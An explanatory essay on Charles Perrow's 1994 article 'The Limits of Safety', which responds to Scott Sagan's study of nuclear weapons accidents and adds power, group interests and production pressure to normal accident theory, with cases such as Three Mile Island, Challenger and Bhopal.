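# Perrow's "The Limits of Safety" (1994): power and production pressure as causes of accidents

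## What had normal accident theory and Scott Sagan said by 1993?

*The Limits of Safety: The Enhancement of a Theory of Accidents* is a 1994 article by the American sociologist Charles Perrow in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management*. It responds to Scott Sagan's 1993 book, also called *The Limits of Safety*. Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, used formerly classified records of accidents and near accidents with American nuclear weapons to test two rival theories of how hazardous technologies fail. He found more support for Perrow's theory than for the other. In the article, Perrow called the book extraordinary and wrote that Sagan had "brought that theory of accidents much closer to maturity". He also extended the theory himself, giving more weight to interests, power and the pressure to produce.

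Normal accident theory grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow prepared a paper for the presidential commission that investigated the accident and published his own interpretation in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) extended the argument to chemical plants, aircraft and ships.

### Complexity and coupling

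Perrow starts from the truism that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Faults can lie in the design, the equipment, the procedures, the operators, the supplies or the surroundings. Designers know this and add backups, buffers and alarms, which can handle most faults when they occur one at a time. But two or more faults, even small ones, can interact in a way that nobody foresaw. The combination can get past the safeguards and confuse the operators, and if the system leaves them no time to work out what is happening, the failure spreads.

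Perrow called this a system accident, or a normal accident. By "normal" he did not mean frequent, and he compared such accidents to dying, which is normal for people even though each of us does it only once. He distinguished these rare accidents from the far more common component failure accidents, in which something breaks with effects that people could have foreseen and so, in principle, prevented.

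Two properties make a system prone to system accidents. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. Perrow calls the opposite linearity. An assembly line is linear because a breakdown in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. In a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, a problem in one stage can spread unexpectedly to the other. Feedback loops and instruments that show the state of the process only indirectly add to the complexity. The second property is tight coupling, a lack of slack or delay between steps. The process cannot wait, its order is fixed, there is only one way to do the job, and the only backups are those the designers included.

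A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both, and Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) gives an example of each. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, so engineers can fully understand the failure of one part and still be unable to stop it from bringing down the rest. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its people and departments constantly interact in unexpected ways, but a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision.

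Perrow drew the two properties as the axes of a chart. He placed nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions and nuclear weapons in the corner where both are high. Some of these systems could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas, and he recommended abandoning those, sharply reducing their scale, or completely redesigning them to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

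### Three Mile Island

A reactor of the Three Mile Island type has two water loops. Water under high pressure in the primary loop carries heat away from the radioactive core. The secondary loop absorbs that heat, which turns its water into steam for the turbine. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, the main pumps of the secondary loop stopped. According to a university course's *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents*, the likely cause was a false signal, set off by perhaps a cup of leaked water. This was the first of Perrow's four failures. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, but the reactor still needed cooling because a reactor gives off heat long after the chain reaction ends.

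Emergency pumps started up, but they moved no water because two valves in their pipes had been left closed after routine work two days earlier. This was the second failure. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, tags hanging from switches on the control panel hid the warning lights, and the operators needed about eight minutes to find the problem. Meanwhile, pressure rose in the primary loop. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, which was the third failure. The fourth was an indicator light that showed the valve as closed because it registered only that the signal to close had been sent. All four failures had come into play within the first thirteen seconds. Over the next two hours and twenty minutes, some 32,000 gallons of coolant, about a third of the total, escaped through the relief valve, which the operators believed was closed.

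The operators then made things worse. Pumps were forcing cold water into the core, but the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank that cushions the primary loop against shocks. Operators learned never to let that tank fill completely, because a full one can't protect the pipes. No instrument showed how much water the core held, so they followed their training and cut back the injection of water, and more than half of the core melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest.

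Whether there were four failures depends partly on how one counts them. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, lists six potential human, design and mechanical failures. Perrow's point that the staff could easily have handled each failure on its own holds for either count.

Somebody had seen the Three Mile Island accident coming. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the water. Davis-Besse was running at about nine percent of capacity and escaped damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactors at both plants, wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with this equipment. The memo was still being passed between departments when the Three Mile Island meltdown happened.

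Perrow did not accept that this made the accident preventable. American utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and no one could tell which ones mattered until afterwards. Operators trained for accidents the designers had anticipated, usually ones with a single main cause, because several failures can combine in nearly endless ways. New safety devices also bring new ways to fail. The plant had installed the misleading light as an improvement after an earlier failure of the same valve. Perrow's best evidence is the history of the memo. Experts at Babcock & Wilcox had held it up because they feared its advice would flood the pressurizer, which operators learned to avoid. The company sent out the new instructions after the accident, but several months later they proved dangerous when operators at another plant followed them, and the industry moved back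 toward something like the old rule.

That last episode shows that more effort would have had no agreed target, but it does not show that this accident could not have been prevented. A light wired to the valve itself would have helped a great deal, and Perrow called the cheaper arrangement "parsimonious". In the 2001 entry he conceded that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard. His claim, which one accident can illustrate but not establish, was that even if people did try hard, some unforeseen combination of failures would still cause an accident somewhere among many plants over many years.

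### Central control, local discretion and high reliability theory

Perrow also thought that the two properties make contradictory demands on management. Tight coupling requires central control, because when steps follow one another fast and in a fixed order, only the people at the top can see the whole system, and everyone else must carry out set responses at once. But in an interactively complex system, small failures can combine in new ways that only the operators closest to the equipment can make sense of, so those operators need the freedom to act. Perrow considered it difficult and perhaps impossible to have both arrangements at the same time. Most of the risky systems he looked at were too centralized. He saw no clear solution apart from massive redesign, which would make the systems less efficient.

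Another group of researchers believed that some organizations had found a way to avoid such accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, accepted that experience supported Perrow's pessimism, but pointed to a few organizations that did dangerous and complicated work almost without failure. They were studying the managers of Pacific Gas & Electric's power grid, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. This work led to high reliability theory.

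The carriers bear directly on Perrow's dilemma. Formally, a carrier is a steep hierarchy, but the researchers found that officers and crew behaved more like colleagues during flight operations. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had the authority and the duty to halt flights without asking anyone, and faced no punishment for halting them wrongly. The carriers also had many backups, including human ones. Before each landing, crews set four separate engines to the weight and speed of the incoming plane so that the arresting cables would stop it safely, and as many as a dozen people listened in on the settings. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had made 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, without one recorded error that cost an aircraft. Experienced crew guessed that the whole fleet had seen six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. Constant training kept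 these practices going even though nearly the entire crew turned over every forty months.

According to Sagan, high reliability theorists commonly assume that "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". The blog essay *High reliability organizations* quotes this passage and his list of ways to do so: leaders who put safety first, redundancy, authority for people close to the danger, a strong culture of reliability, continuous training, and learning from past accidents.

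The record is impressive, but it covers less than the theory's name suggests. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the subject, points out that the original studies looked at subunits. Flight operations are only one part of what a carrier does. Reliability also required continued spending. Rochlin and colleagues followed one ship whose preparation for deployment the Navy had shortened by two weeks to save money, and they saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

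### Sagan's test

Nuclear weapons seemed likely to support high reliability theory. There had never been an accidental nuclear detonation, American leaders made preventing accidental war a top priority, and the people handling the weapons lived under military discipline. Sagan therefore treated nuclear weapons as a hard test for Perrow's normal accident theory. For each case, Sagan asked whether the safeguards that high reliability theorists recommend were present, and whether those safeguards had kept the weapons safe.

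The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group whose list of mishaps follows Sagan where accounts differ, describes one case from the Cuban missile crisis. Around midnight on October 25, 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which automatically triggered alarms at other bases in the area. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the horn for launching interceptor aircraft armed with nuclear missiles. The pilots knew there would be no practice drills at that level of alert, so they believed war had begun. Their planes were already starting down the runway when a call to Duluth revealed the mistake, and a car raced out from the command center to stop them.

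Perrow's theory is easy to see in this incident. An automatic link between bases let a harmless intruder at one trigger an old wiring fault at another, and a sensible precaution (no drills in a crisis) took away the pilots' best reason to doubt the alarm. Sagan told Racket, in *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021), that it would still have taken "many steps to all-out nuclear war", though he stressed that each of these weapons would have been in the hands of a single pilot.

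The crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 bears more directly on redundancy. Thule had a radar station for early warning of missile attack, and headquarters had three ways of knowing whether the station still existed: a direct radio link, a detector for nuclear explosions, and a radio relay through a B-52 circling nearby. When the bomber caught fire and crashed seven miles from the base, the conventional explosives in its nuclear weapons went off, but the nuclear charges did not. If one had, both radio links would have gone dead and the detector would have reported a nuclear blast, just as in a Soviet attack. The third safeguard could therefore have caused a nuclear explosion and made it look like an enemy attack.

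Sagan concluded from such cases that two elements of Perrow's theory needed more weight. One was bounded rationality, the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon's idea that people decide with limited information, attention and time. A test launch during the missile crisis illustrates this well. In Sagan's account, which Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) reproduces, crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California were fitting nuclear warheads to the missiles around an Atlas scheduled for a test flight. They launched the Atlas as planned at 4 a.m. on October 26, without further orders from Washington, where leaders were busy watching the missiles in Cuba.

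The other element was group interests, the aims of units and people inside an organization, which can differ from its official goal of safety. Perrow later summarized the finding by saying that these interests made training ineffective and often kept organizations from learning, and that they took priority over safety, as did production pressures and "macho" values. The records show at least one clear failure to learn. In August 1962 a B-52 crew strayed to within 300 miles of Soviet airspace, and the Air Force decided on a less provocative route. The orders had not gone out by October, so bombers flew the old route around the clock throughout the crisis.

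In 1984 Perrow attributed system accidents mostly to the structure of the technology. Sagan also attributed them to the organization, because training, discipline and learning work worst in the systems that need them most. Perrow took up this organizational explanation in 1994. Sagan predicted that a serious accident would eventually occur unless the posture of the US nuclear arsenal changed radically.

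### The critique by Leveson and colleagues

High reliability researchers replied to Sagan in 1994, but a more basic objection came later, from engineering. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out that Sagan's near misses can be read as evidence of either luck or robust defences. The Duluth alarm fits both readings. A bear and a wiring fault nearly sent planes carrying nuclear weapons into the air, but people close to the problem checked, used their judgement and stopped the planes, much as high reliability theorists would wish.

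The absence of an accidental war is also weak evidence that the risk was low. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calculates that if each of twenty incidents had carried a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the chance of surviving all of them would have been 0.99 to the twentieth power, or 82 percent. At 1 in 1,000 it would have been 98 percent. Survival is likely in both cases, although the risk per incident differs tenfold. Near misses can show whether a particular safeguard worked as its designers intended, and the Thule case is hard to explain away on that narrower question.

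Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow's chart does not match the accident record. He placed aircraft and nuclear weapons in its most dangerous corner, yet commercial flying has a very low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. Mining and manufacturing rank low on the chart but have killed many people. Perrow can partly answer that his theory concerns system accidents, and that he expected mines and factories to have ordinary, preventable ones. But then total accident rates cannot test the theory. To test it, someone would have to rate each system's complexity and coupling without looking at its accidents, then count its system accidents separately. Perrow admitted in a footnote to his book that he might instead have inferred how complex and tightly coupled a system was from a rough idea of how often it failed.

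The engineers propose rating individual designs instead of whole industries. Air traffic control is safe, they argue, because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft, which also makes it a poor example for high reliability theory. Nuclear plants can differ too. Perrow reported that Canada's reactors were said to be more forgiving than American ones and far less efficient, and that American utilities had taken a compact design from the nuclear navy and scaled it up to an unsafe size to make power cheaper. On this view, people largely choose how complex and tightly coupled a system is, often for financial reasons.

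## What did Perrow add about power and production pressure?

If people choose how complex and tightly coupled a system is, it matters who chooses and what they gain. Perrow had long studied such questions, and by its third edition in 1986, his textbook *Complex Organizations* used power to explain both how organizations work internally and how they affect society. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, however, Perrow (2012) recalled quickly deciding that at Three Mile Island "something other than power was at work here", namely complexity and tight coupling.

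Power remained part of Perrow's thinking about accidents, but it stayed in the background until Sagan's book appeared. In 1986 he wrote that he was concerned with control by operators and also by "elites deciding what kind of risks the rest of us should run" (quoted in *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on another sociologist of disasters). In the afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow admitted that he had touched only in passing on the two ideas Sagan stressed, bounded rationality and group interests, and he credited Sagan with making both explicit tools of analysis. The blog post *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022) excerpts the afterword.

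Perrow tied bounded rationality to "garbage can theory", developed by the organization theorist James March and his colleagues. In the organizations they described, problems and solutions meet almost at random because people come and go, goals are unclear and the timing is bad. Perrow expected this to happen often in risky systems because they face so much uncertainty. He tied group interests to power theory, which treats an organization as a tool that groups inside and outside it use for their own ends.

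The two theories can explain the same failure differently. In 1962, the Air Force was slow to move its bombers to a less provocative route. The staff may have lost track of the decision, or a command that preferred the old route may have been in no hurry. Better procedures would fix the first problem, but the second needs someone who can overrule the command. Perrow worried that the garbage can metaphor hides intentions and conflicts of interest, and he praised Sagan for investigating the role of group interests instead of assuming it.

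He was firmer about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had attributed the decision to launch to the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a warning sign as normal because no disaster has followed it. Perrow answered that engineers had opposed the launch the night before, pounding tables and raising their voices, and were told to think like managers. "We miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power", he wrote. But he conceded that the engineers had failed to arrange their data in a way that made the danger of cold weather hard to dispute.

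### From production pressure to a system accident

Perrow kept production pressure out of his definition of a system accident. In *Accidents, Normal* he wrote that in the purest cases there is no such pressure, and no designer, manager or operator has done anything seriously wrong. But pressure makes small failures more common, as when a manager postpones a repair or an operator skips a check to save time, and this gives failures more chances to interact.

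As an invented example, suppose an accident requires four independent faults at once, and each is present 1 percent of the time. The probability that all four coincide is 0.01 to the fourth power, or 1 in 100 million. If pressure raises each fault's probability to 2 percent, the probability that they coincide rises to 16 in 100 million. It doubles once for each fault, so a general loss of care raises the probability of an accident by a larger factor when the accident requires more faults.

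Faults in a real plant are seldom independent, because one deadline can hurry the maintenance crew, cut training short and delay repairs. Suppose the plant is rushed a tenth of the time, and each of the four faults is present 5.5 percent of the time during a rush and 0.5 percent otherwise. Each fault still averages 1 percent over the year, so an inspector who checked only the yearly averages would notice nothing wrong. But all four faults now coincide about 92 times in 100 million moments, nearly always during a rush.

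Halving every fault rate in the first example makes the coincidence sixteen times rarer, so extra care can greatly reduce the risk even if, as Perrow argued, it can never remove it. His case for abandoning some systems therefore depends heavily on how terrible a single accident would be.

Pressure can also make a system more complex and more tightly coupled. Perrow's chapter on shipping describes the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker bound for Milford Haven in Wales in 1967. An agent of British Petroleum had told the captain that if he missed the high tide, he would have to wait five days for another. He also needed to arrive four hours early to pump oil between tanks, which would reduce the ship's depth in the water by two inches. To save about six hours, he took a shortcut through the Scilly Isles at full speed. Fishing boats kept him from making his last turn on time. When he realized he had gone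 too far, the ship did not respond to the wheel because he had left the steering on automatic. The wreck spilled 100,000 tons of oil.

Perrow thought economic pressure contributed to the captain's choice of a route that brought the ship closer to other hazards and used up its slack. The voyage had moved toward the dangerous corner of Perrow's chart, although the ship's technology hadn't changed. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, later made this kind of movement the center of a general theory. According to *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety*, he described how systems migrate toward high risk under competitive and economic pressure.

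Heavy pressure does not always lead to a bad safety record. When Perrow interviewed air traffic controllers, he assumed their main job was to keep the system safe. In the 1999 afterword he conceded that the writer William Langewiesche had understood them better. They judged themselves by how efficiently they used valuable landing slots, and safety was a constraint on that work. Yet the spacing rules that Leveson and colleagues credited for the system's safety preserve some slack however busy the controllers are, whereas the captain of the *Torrey Canyon* could give up his slack on his own authority.

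### Why preventable accidents persist

The best-known accidents after 1984 did not fit the book's central idea. Perrow wrote in 2001 that *Challenger*, the Bhopal gas leak in India, the Chernobyl nuclear explosion and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were all avoidable, because designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes.

Perrow changed his mind about Fukushima, the Japanese nuclear plant where reactors melted down after an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011. That November, Perrow (2011) still cited it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as an example of the unpredictable, cascading disasters that complex, tightly coupled systems inevitably produce. By December 2012 the plant's owner had admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, and Perrow blamed the disaster on management failures, which complexity and coupling had aided but not caused. He now described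 a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to be safe. Few organizations under production pressure would meet that condition, so interests and power have to explain a large share of serious accidents. Andrew Hopkins (1999), in *The limits of normal accident theory*, had already objected that such additions replace the theory.

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's first explanation for why organizations fail to stop preventable accidents, even when thousands of lives are at stake, was production pressure. He thought this pressure was growing because of global competition, privatization, deregulation and regulators who had not kept up with the number of risky systems. Accidents in American petrochemical plants were rising, apparently because the companies had expanded without hiring more unionized employees. They gave maintenance and shutdown overhauls, the most dangerous work,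 to contractors whose workers were inexperienced, poorly trained and poorly paid. Maintenance can also easily introduce small failures, like the closed valves at Three Mile Island.

The petrochemical industry's safety figures did not include the contractors' deaths. Some contractors were too small to have to report accidents at all. Others reported theirs in a general category that nobody could trace to the industry, let alone to a company such as Shell. "Both risks and statistics are thus exported", Perrow wrote in the 1999 afterword. His evidence for the rise in accidents included an insurance broker's survey of large property losses. Such losses could also rise because there were more plants or because plants were worth more, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of contract labor. The gap in the figures is still a problem, because a company can improve its official record by having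 contractors do the dangerous work.

His second answer was that the people who investigate accidents often have an interest in the result. They usually blame the operators first, including pilots and ships' officers. If the operators were at fault, the company needs only new or better-trained ones and can carry on without changing the design or the working conditions.

Perrow's best evidence came from his graduate student Leo Tasca, who studied four collisions between ships and stationary objects. The Coast Guard and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, had reported on each one, and the injured parties had sued. In all four cases, the official finding played down or ignored facts that would have made the shipowners liable, and the claimants won with evidence that came out at trial. Perrow had relied on one of these reports in his own book, though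 with some skepticism. The errors all favored the shipowners, but four lawsuits that the claimants won can't show how common the bias was.

Even an investigator with nothing to gain can draw the wrong conclusion from an accident. In a passage from the 1994 article that *Barry Turner* reproduces, Perrow called accident investigations "left censored" because they cover only the systems that failed and leave out similar ones that did not. (Statisticians would more often call this selecting on the outcome.) If investigators find conditions A and B after an explosion, they blame A and B, although other plants may have run for years with both. The real difference may be a third condition that no one has noticed or corrected.

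A mining statistic has the same problem. Half of the miners killed in one set of accidents had worked at their particular job for less than a year. Perrow pointed out that this can't show whether inexperience raises the risk of death unless one also knows what share of all miners were that new. His criticism also applies to much of his own evidence, since he built his theory largely from accidents and near accidents.

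In the same passage Perrow credited Turner with noticing that investigations turn ill-structured problems into well-structured ones. The report lays out a clear chain of causes that nobody at a plant could have seen beforehand. Inspectors can show the same kind of hindsight. Shortly before a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia, federal inspectors declared the plant very safe. After the leak they returned, called the plant an accident waiting to happen, and fined the company.

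The third answer was the socialization of risk, in which the public bears the losses from accidents while those who run the system keep the gains. Perrow's example was Swiss Re, then the world's second-largest reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers). It collected premiums in dozens of currencies and found that it could earn more by trading those currencies than by insuring property, so it hired more traders and cut the number of property inspectors. The remaining inspectors had too little time to rate each risk properly, and the company encouraged them to accept dangerous properties for the premiums.

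Suppose a factory pays a premium of $100 and its expected claims are $110. An ordinary insurer would turn it away, charge more or insist on repairs. An insurer that can earn another $20 by trading with the premium makes $10 by accepting the factory as it is. Perrow says that Swiss Re's losses from fires and explosions did rise, but that its trading profits more than covered them and the public bore the consequences of the extra accidents. This could happen without anyone at the company wanting a fire, because the company no longer had a reason to press its customers to be careful, as insurers traditionally had.

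### What elites gain

Perrow used "elites" to mean the people with the power to decide which risky systems get built and how they are run. In a passage quoted by CAIDA, an internet research group in California, he warned that people may come to believe military superiority and private profits are worth the risks. He also gave a reason for hope, calling these technologies "systems that elites have constructed, and thus can be changed or abandoned".

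Sometimes the saving is small. Perrow reported that General Motors rejected its engineers' warnings that the Corvair would flip over for lack of a $15 stabilizing bar. That saving adds up for a manufacturer, while the people in the cars that crash suffer the injuries. Perrow agreed with the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff that cost-benefit analysis does not deal with this problem, because it adds up gains and losses without accounting for who gets which. He also objected to comparing the risks that companies impose for profit with those that people choose for pleasure, such as skiing.

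Elites could hardly continue in this way if every serious failure killed thousands of people. Perrow drew this lesson from Bhopal. Shortly after midnight on December 3, 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant there and killed dozens of nearby residents within minutes, according to a review of *Normal Accidents*. Perrow put the final death toll at between 4,000 and 10,000. Hundreds of chemical plants had been capable of such a disaster for decades, but it had happened only once.

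Perrow argues in *Accidents, Normal* that a catastrophe, like a system accident, requires many things to go wrong together. There must be a large amount of toxic or explosive material, and the wind must blow the wrong way or a spark must set it off. People must live nearby, in houses that don't keep the gas out, with no warning and little help from the plant. In 1974 an explosion destroyed the Flixborough chemical plant in England and damaged part of the nearby town, but it was a Saturday, so few workers were at the plant and most of the townspeople were out shopping.

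The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal, but each time the other conditions for a disaster were missing. Perrow suggested that the difficulty of killing hundreds or thousands of people at once may be an important reason why elites keep building risky systems. A company can easily take a harmless release as proof that its precautions work, even if the neighbors were safe only because of the wind. Seventeen releases without a catastrophe prove little about the risk, because even if each had carried a 16 percent chance of catastrophe, there would have been about a 5 percent chance that none of them caused one.

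Perrow called the airlines an "error-avoiding" system and shipping an "error-inducing" one. Elites may be more careful when they share the danger. Executives and senior officials fly often, but few live next to a chemical plant or work on a tanker. In the 1999 afterword, though, Perrow suspected that the bias in shipping investigations came from a lack of powerful organizations with competing interests. Unions were weak or absent, the shipping companies' customers were fragmented, and the Coast Guard had lost strength. He thought the NTSB's aviation branch would be less biased.

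Exposing powerful people to a danger does not seem to be enough to ensure safety. Perrow reported that the air accident rate in Africa was 26 times that of the United States, although powerful Africans fly too. Nuclear war would threaten leaders too, yet Sagan found that group interests took priority over safety in the American nuclear forces. Sharing a danger probably helps most when people can see it and do something about it, for example by choosing another airline. Perrow argued that markets offer at least rudimentary protection when people have some control over a risk, and that the government must step in when they have none.

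### Perrow's remedies

In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, Perrow (1999) proposed several structural changes, which he admitted would be difficult. Designers should divide a system into units and monitor the links between them, even though this is less efficient. They should prefer a robust design to an elegant but sensitive one. They should include safety measures from the start, because those added later cause a disproportionate share of accidents. One example is the misleading indicator light that contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Managers should explicitly assign some people to be skeptical and work out the worst cases, and should reward those who report errors.

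Aviation already had a good system for reporting errors. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia after a confusing map and a misunderstanding with air traffic control. United Airlines had warned its pilots of the same hazard through an internal reporting program, but TWA had no such program. An earlier national program, under the Federal Aviation Administration, had failed because pilots and controllers did not support it. After the crash, the agency let NASA supervise a new one and promised immunity to those who reported, except in extreme cases. The new program soon received more than 4,000 reports a year. Perrow wanted the nuclear and shipping industries to have a similar system.

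Perrow thought the most important change was to give outside stakeholders a larger role in accident investigations and the reforms that follow. This would create a dense network of independent organizations that "keeps the risky system honest". In Tasca's four collisions, for example, the claimants' lawyers brought out what the official investigators had passed over. The claimants wanted damages, so they weren't neutral, but outsiders can be useful without being neutral as long as they have access to the evidence and don't all want the same answer.

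In 2001 Perrow also proposed measures to make accidents expensive for the companies that cause them, which would directly counter the socialization of risk. He recommended sites farther from large populations and repeated his earlier advice to shrink, decouple or close the most dangerous systems. He wrote that there was no engineering need to store spent fuel rods in pools on top of nuclear power plants, where a power failure could set them off.

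Most of these remedies cost money, reduce efficiency, or expose managers to scrutiny, and the people who would have to approve them often profit from the current arrangement. Perrow expected the most resistance from secret organizations that gather intelligence and carry out covert actions. He also considered these organizations especially vulnerable to complexity.

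## Does the addition survive its critics and the accident data?

All of these remedies assume that interests and production pressure cause accidents. If they do, complexity and coupling might add little to the explanation. Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, complained that normal accident theory covers only a very small category of accidents, defines its terms too loosely to identify them, and has little relevance to policy. He thought that adding interest groups and power did not fix these faults, because it amounted to a different theory.

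The worry is serious because if Perrow can explain blameless accidents by the structure of the technology and all the others by the interests of the people in charge, no accident can count as evidence against his theory. Fukushima moved from the first group to the second as soon as new facts came out. The theory can avoid this problem only if its two halves explain different things.

### What complexity and coupling still explain

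One accident in *Normal Accidents* shows what the original half of Perrow's theory can explain without the addition. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* was heading up the Mississippi near New Orleans when it grazed a sunken wreck. Some charts showed the wreck in the wrong place and gave its depth from a time when the river was higher. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat and leaked along a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. Trained firefighters later opened a door and met a series of explosions, caused by the heat bursting three small gas tanks that the crew had stored there as empty. The firefighters thought the oil was still producing explosive gas, so they gave up on that part of the ship.

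The ship's layout, rather than any deadline or budget cut, explains how a scrape on the hull became an explosion in the engine room.

A second case, which Perrow discusses in the 1999 afterword, needs both halves of the explanation. In 1994, two US fighter jets shot down two friendly helicopters over northern Iraq in perfect weather, although the helicopters were on an announced flight. Scott Snook of the US military academy at West Point called this a normal accident without any failures. During three years of safe daily operations, the fighter pilots, the helicopter units and the crews of the radar planes had each moved away from the written procedures in small ways that saved time or solved a local problem, which Snook called "practical drift". The wish to save effort can explain why each group took its shortcuts, but we have to look at how the shortcuts interacted to explain why they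 suddenly proved fatal after three years without harm.

So pressure helps determine how many small faults and deviations a system contains, and complexity and coupling determine how they interact. The combined theory predicts, as neither half does alone, that the same cut in maintenance will do more harm in a complex, tightly coupled plant than in a simple, loosely coupled one. The statistical studies described below measure financial pressure but not complexity or coupling, so they don't test this prediction.

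Managers do not always choose complexity, either. Perrow cites research by the chemical engineer Frederick Wolf and his colleagues, who found that the largest and most complex refineries in their sample were also the oldest, at about 70 years. People had been modifying, adding and linking processes for longer than anyone working there could remember.

In a later commentary, Perrow accepted that the misuse of bureaucratic power could explain some accidents, but he still traced system accidents to the system itself. Hopkins is right that the argument about power can stand without the rest of Perrow's theory, and it probably explains many more accidents. But someone who knew only about the pressure on an organization could not have predicted the oil's path through the tanker.

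### The 1994 exchange

Perrow's article appeared in a special issue that also included the Berkeley researchers behind high reliability theory. Sagan had presented them as the optimists and Perrow as the pessimist in a contest between two theories. Todd La Porte, the group's founder, responded that its work did not compete with Perrow's and wanted readers to treat it as a follow-up, but Perrow disagreed that high reliability theory could be an offspring of his own (Bourrier, 2011, *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project*).

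La Porte's position depended partly on how much the group had claimed. His colleague Gene Rochlin had already called the label "high reliability organization" unfortunate in 1993, because it suggested that the group was applying an absolute and fixed standard of performance. He thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. The original definition covered only organizations that society required to operate without failure. The researchers never counted NASA among them.

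That definition brings the Berkeley group closer to Perrow than either side admitted. If reliability depends on outsiders who refuse to tolerate failure, an organization whose failures nobody punishes has little reason to become reliable. Perrow's addition concerns those organizations. High reliability theory describes what people do once outsiders demand reliability, but not who those outsiders are or whether they have the power to enforce the demand.

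Perrow also suspected the Berkeley researchers of getting too close to the people they studied. The researchers had spent long periods watching ordinary work, whereas Perrow and Sagan relied on documents, many written after something had gone wrong. Observers do depend on their hosts for access and may come to share their outlook.

The way the group chose its cases is a bigger difficulty. It selected organizations that already seemed to perform exceptionally well and never intended to draw a large sample and check which ones qualified. This is the reverse of the fault Perrow found in accident investigations. Constant training and many backups may have kept the aircraft carriers safe, but to know that, one would also need to look for organizations that trained as hard, had as many backups and still failed.

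Karlene Roberts, another member of the group, said in 1988 that Perrow looked at these organizations as an engineer would, not as a sociologist. By 1994 the complaint no longer applied. Sagan's contribution to the exchange was called *Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability*, and the group interests he had found in the nuclear forces are the natural place to start one. If reliability is political, it should vary with the bargaining power of the people accidents hurt. Later research on workplace injuries gives this some support.

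### Challenger: culture or power

The dispute over the *Challenger* launch concerns how production pressure reaches the people who make decisions. The shuttle broke up because rubber-like seals called O-rings failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster gave an explanation close to Perrow's. According to Vaughan's summary in *Theorizing disaster* (2004), the commission concluded that budget cuts had forced NASA to operate like a cost-efficient business, and that managers under extraordinary schedule pressure had then knowingly taken a chance, broken internal rules and kept the engineers' objections from their superiors.

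Vaughan at first believed this. Her earlier work on corporate crime held that competition and scarcity push organizations to break rules, and NASA looked like a perfect example. She compared the three most controversial alleged violations with NASA's own procedures and, in her thirteenth month of work, discovered that the managers had followed the rules. She dropped her hypothesis and reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the interviewees had never testified before the commission.

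Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake and not misconduct. The normalization of deviance had begun with a little damage to the O-rings and continued until flying with damaged seals was routine. Production pressure still has a place in this account, since according to Bourrier, Vaughan held that constant budget constraints, along with other factors, had produced the culture in which this could happen. But much of its effect came years before the launch, as it changed what people at NASA regarded as an acceptable risk.

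Perrow thought this let the managers off too lightly. In the 1999 afterword he objected that Vaughan had ignored evidence of waste and corruption at NASA and played down several critical accounts of the managers' conduct, including one by Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch. He also argued that much of the evidence in Vaughan's own book showed managers exercising power.

The two explanations fit different parts of the record. Vaughan's is better for the years up to 1985, when reports of damaged seals passed through the ordinary procedures and nobody needed to overrule anyone. It is weaker for the night before the launch. By then the engineers no longer regarded the risk as normal, so shared habits of thought can't explain why their objections failed. Vaughan could answer that the managers still believed the seals were safe enough, and her finding that they followed the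 rules supports that. But people with enough power seldom need to break rules, so her finding doesn't settle the matter.

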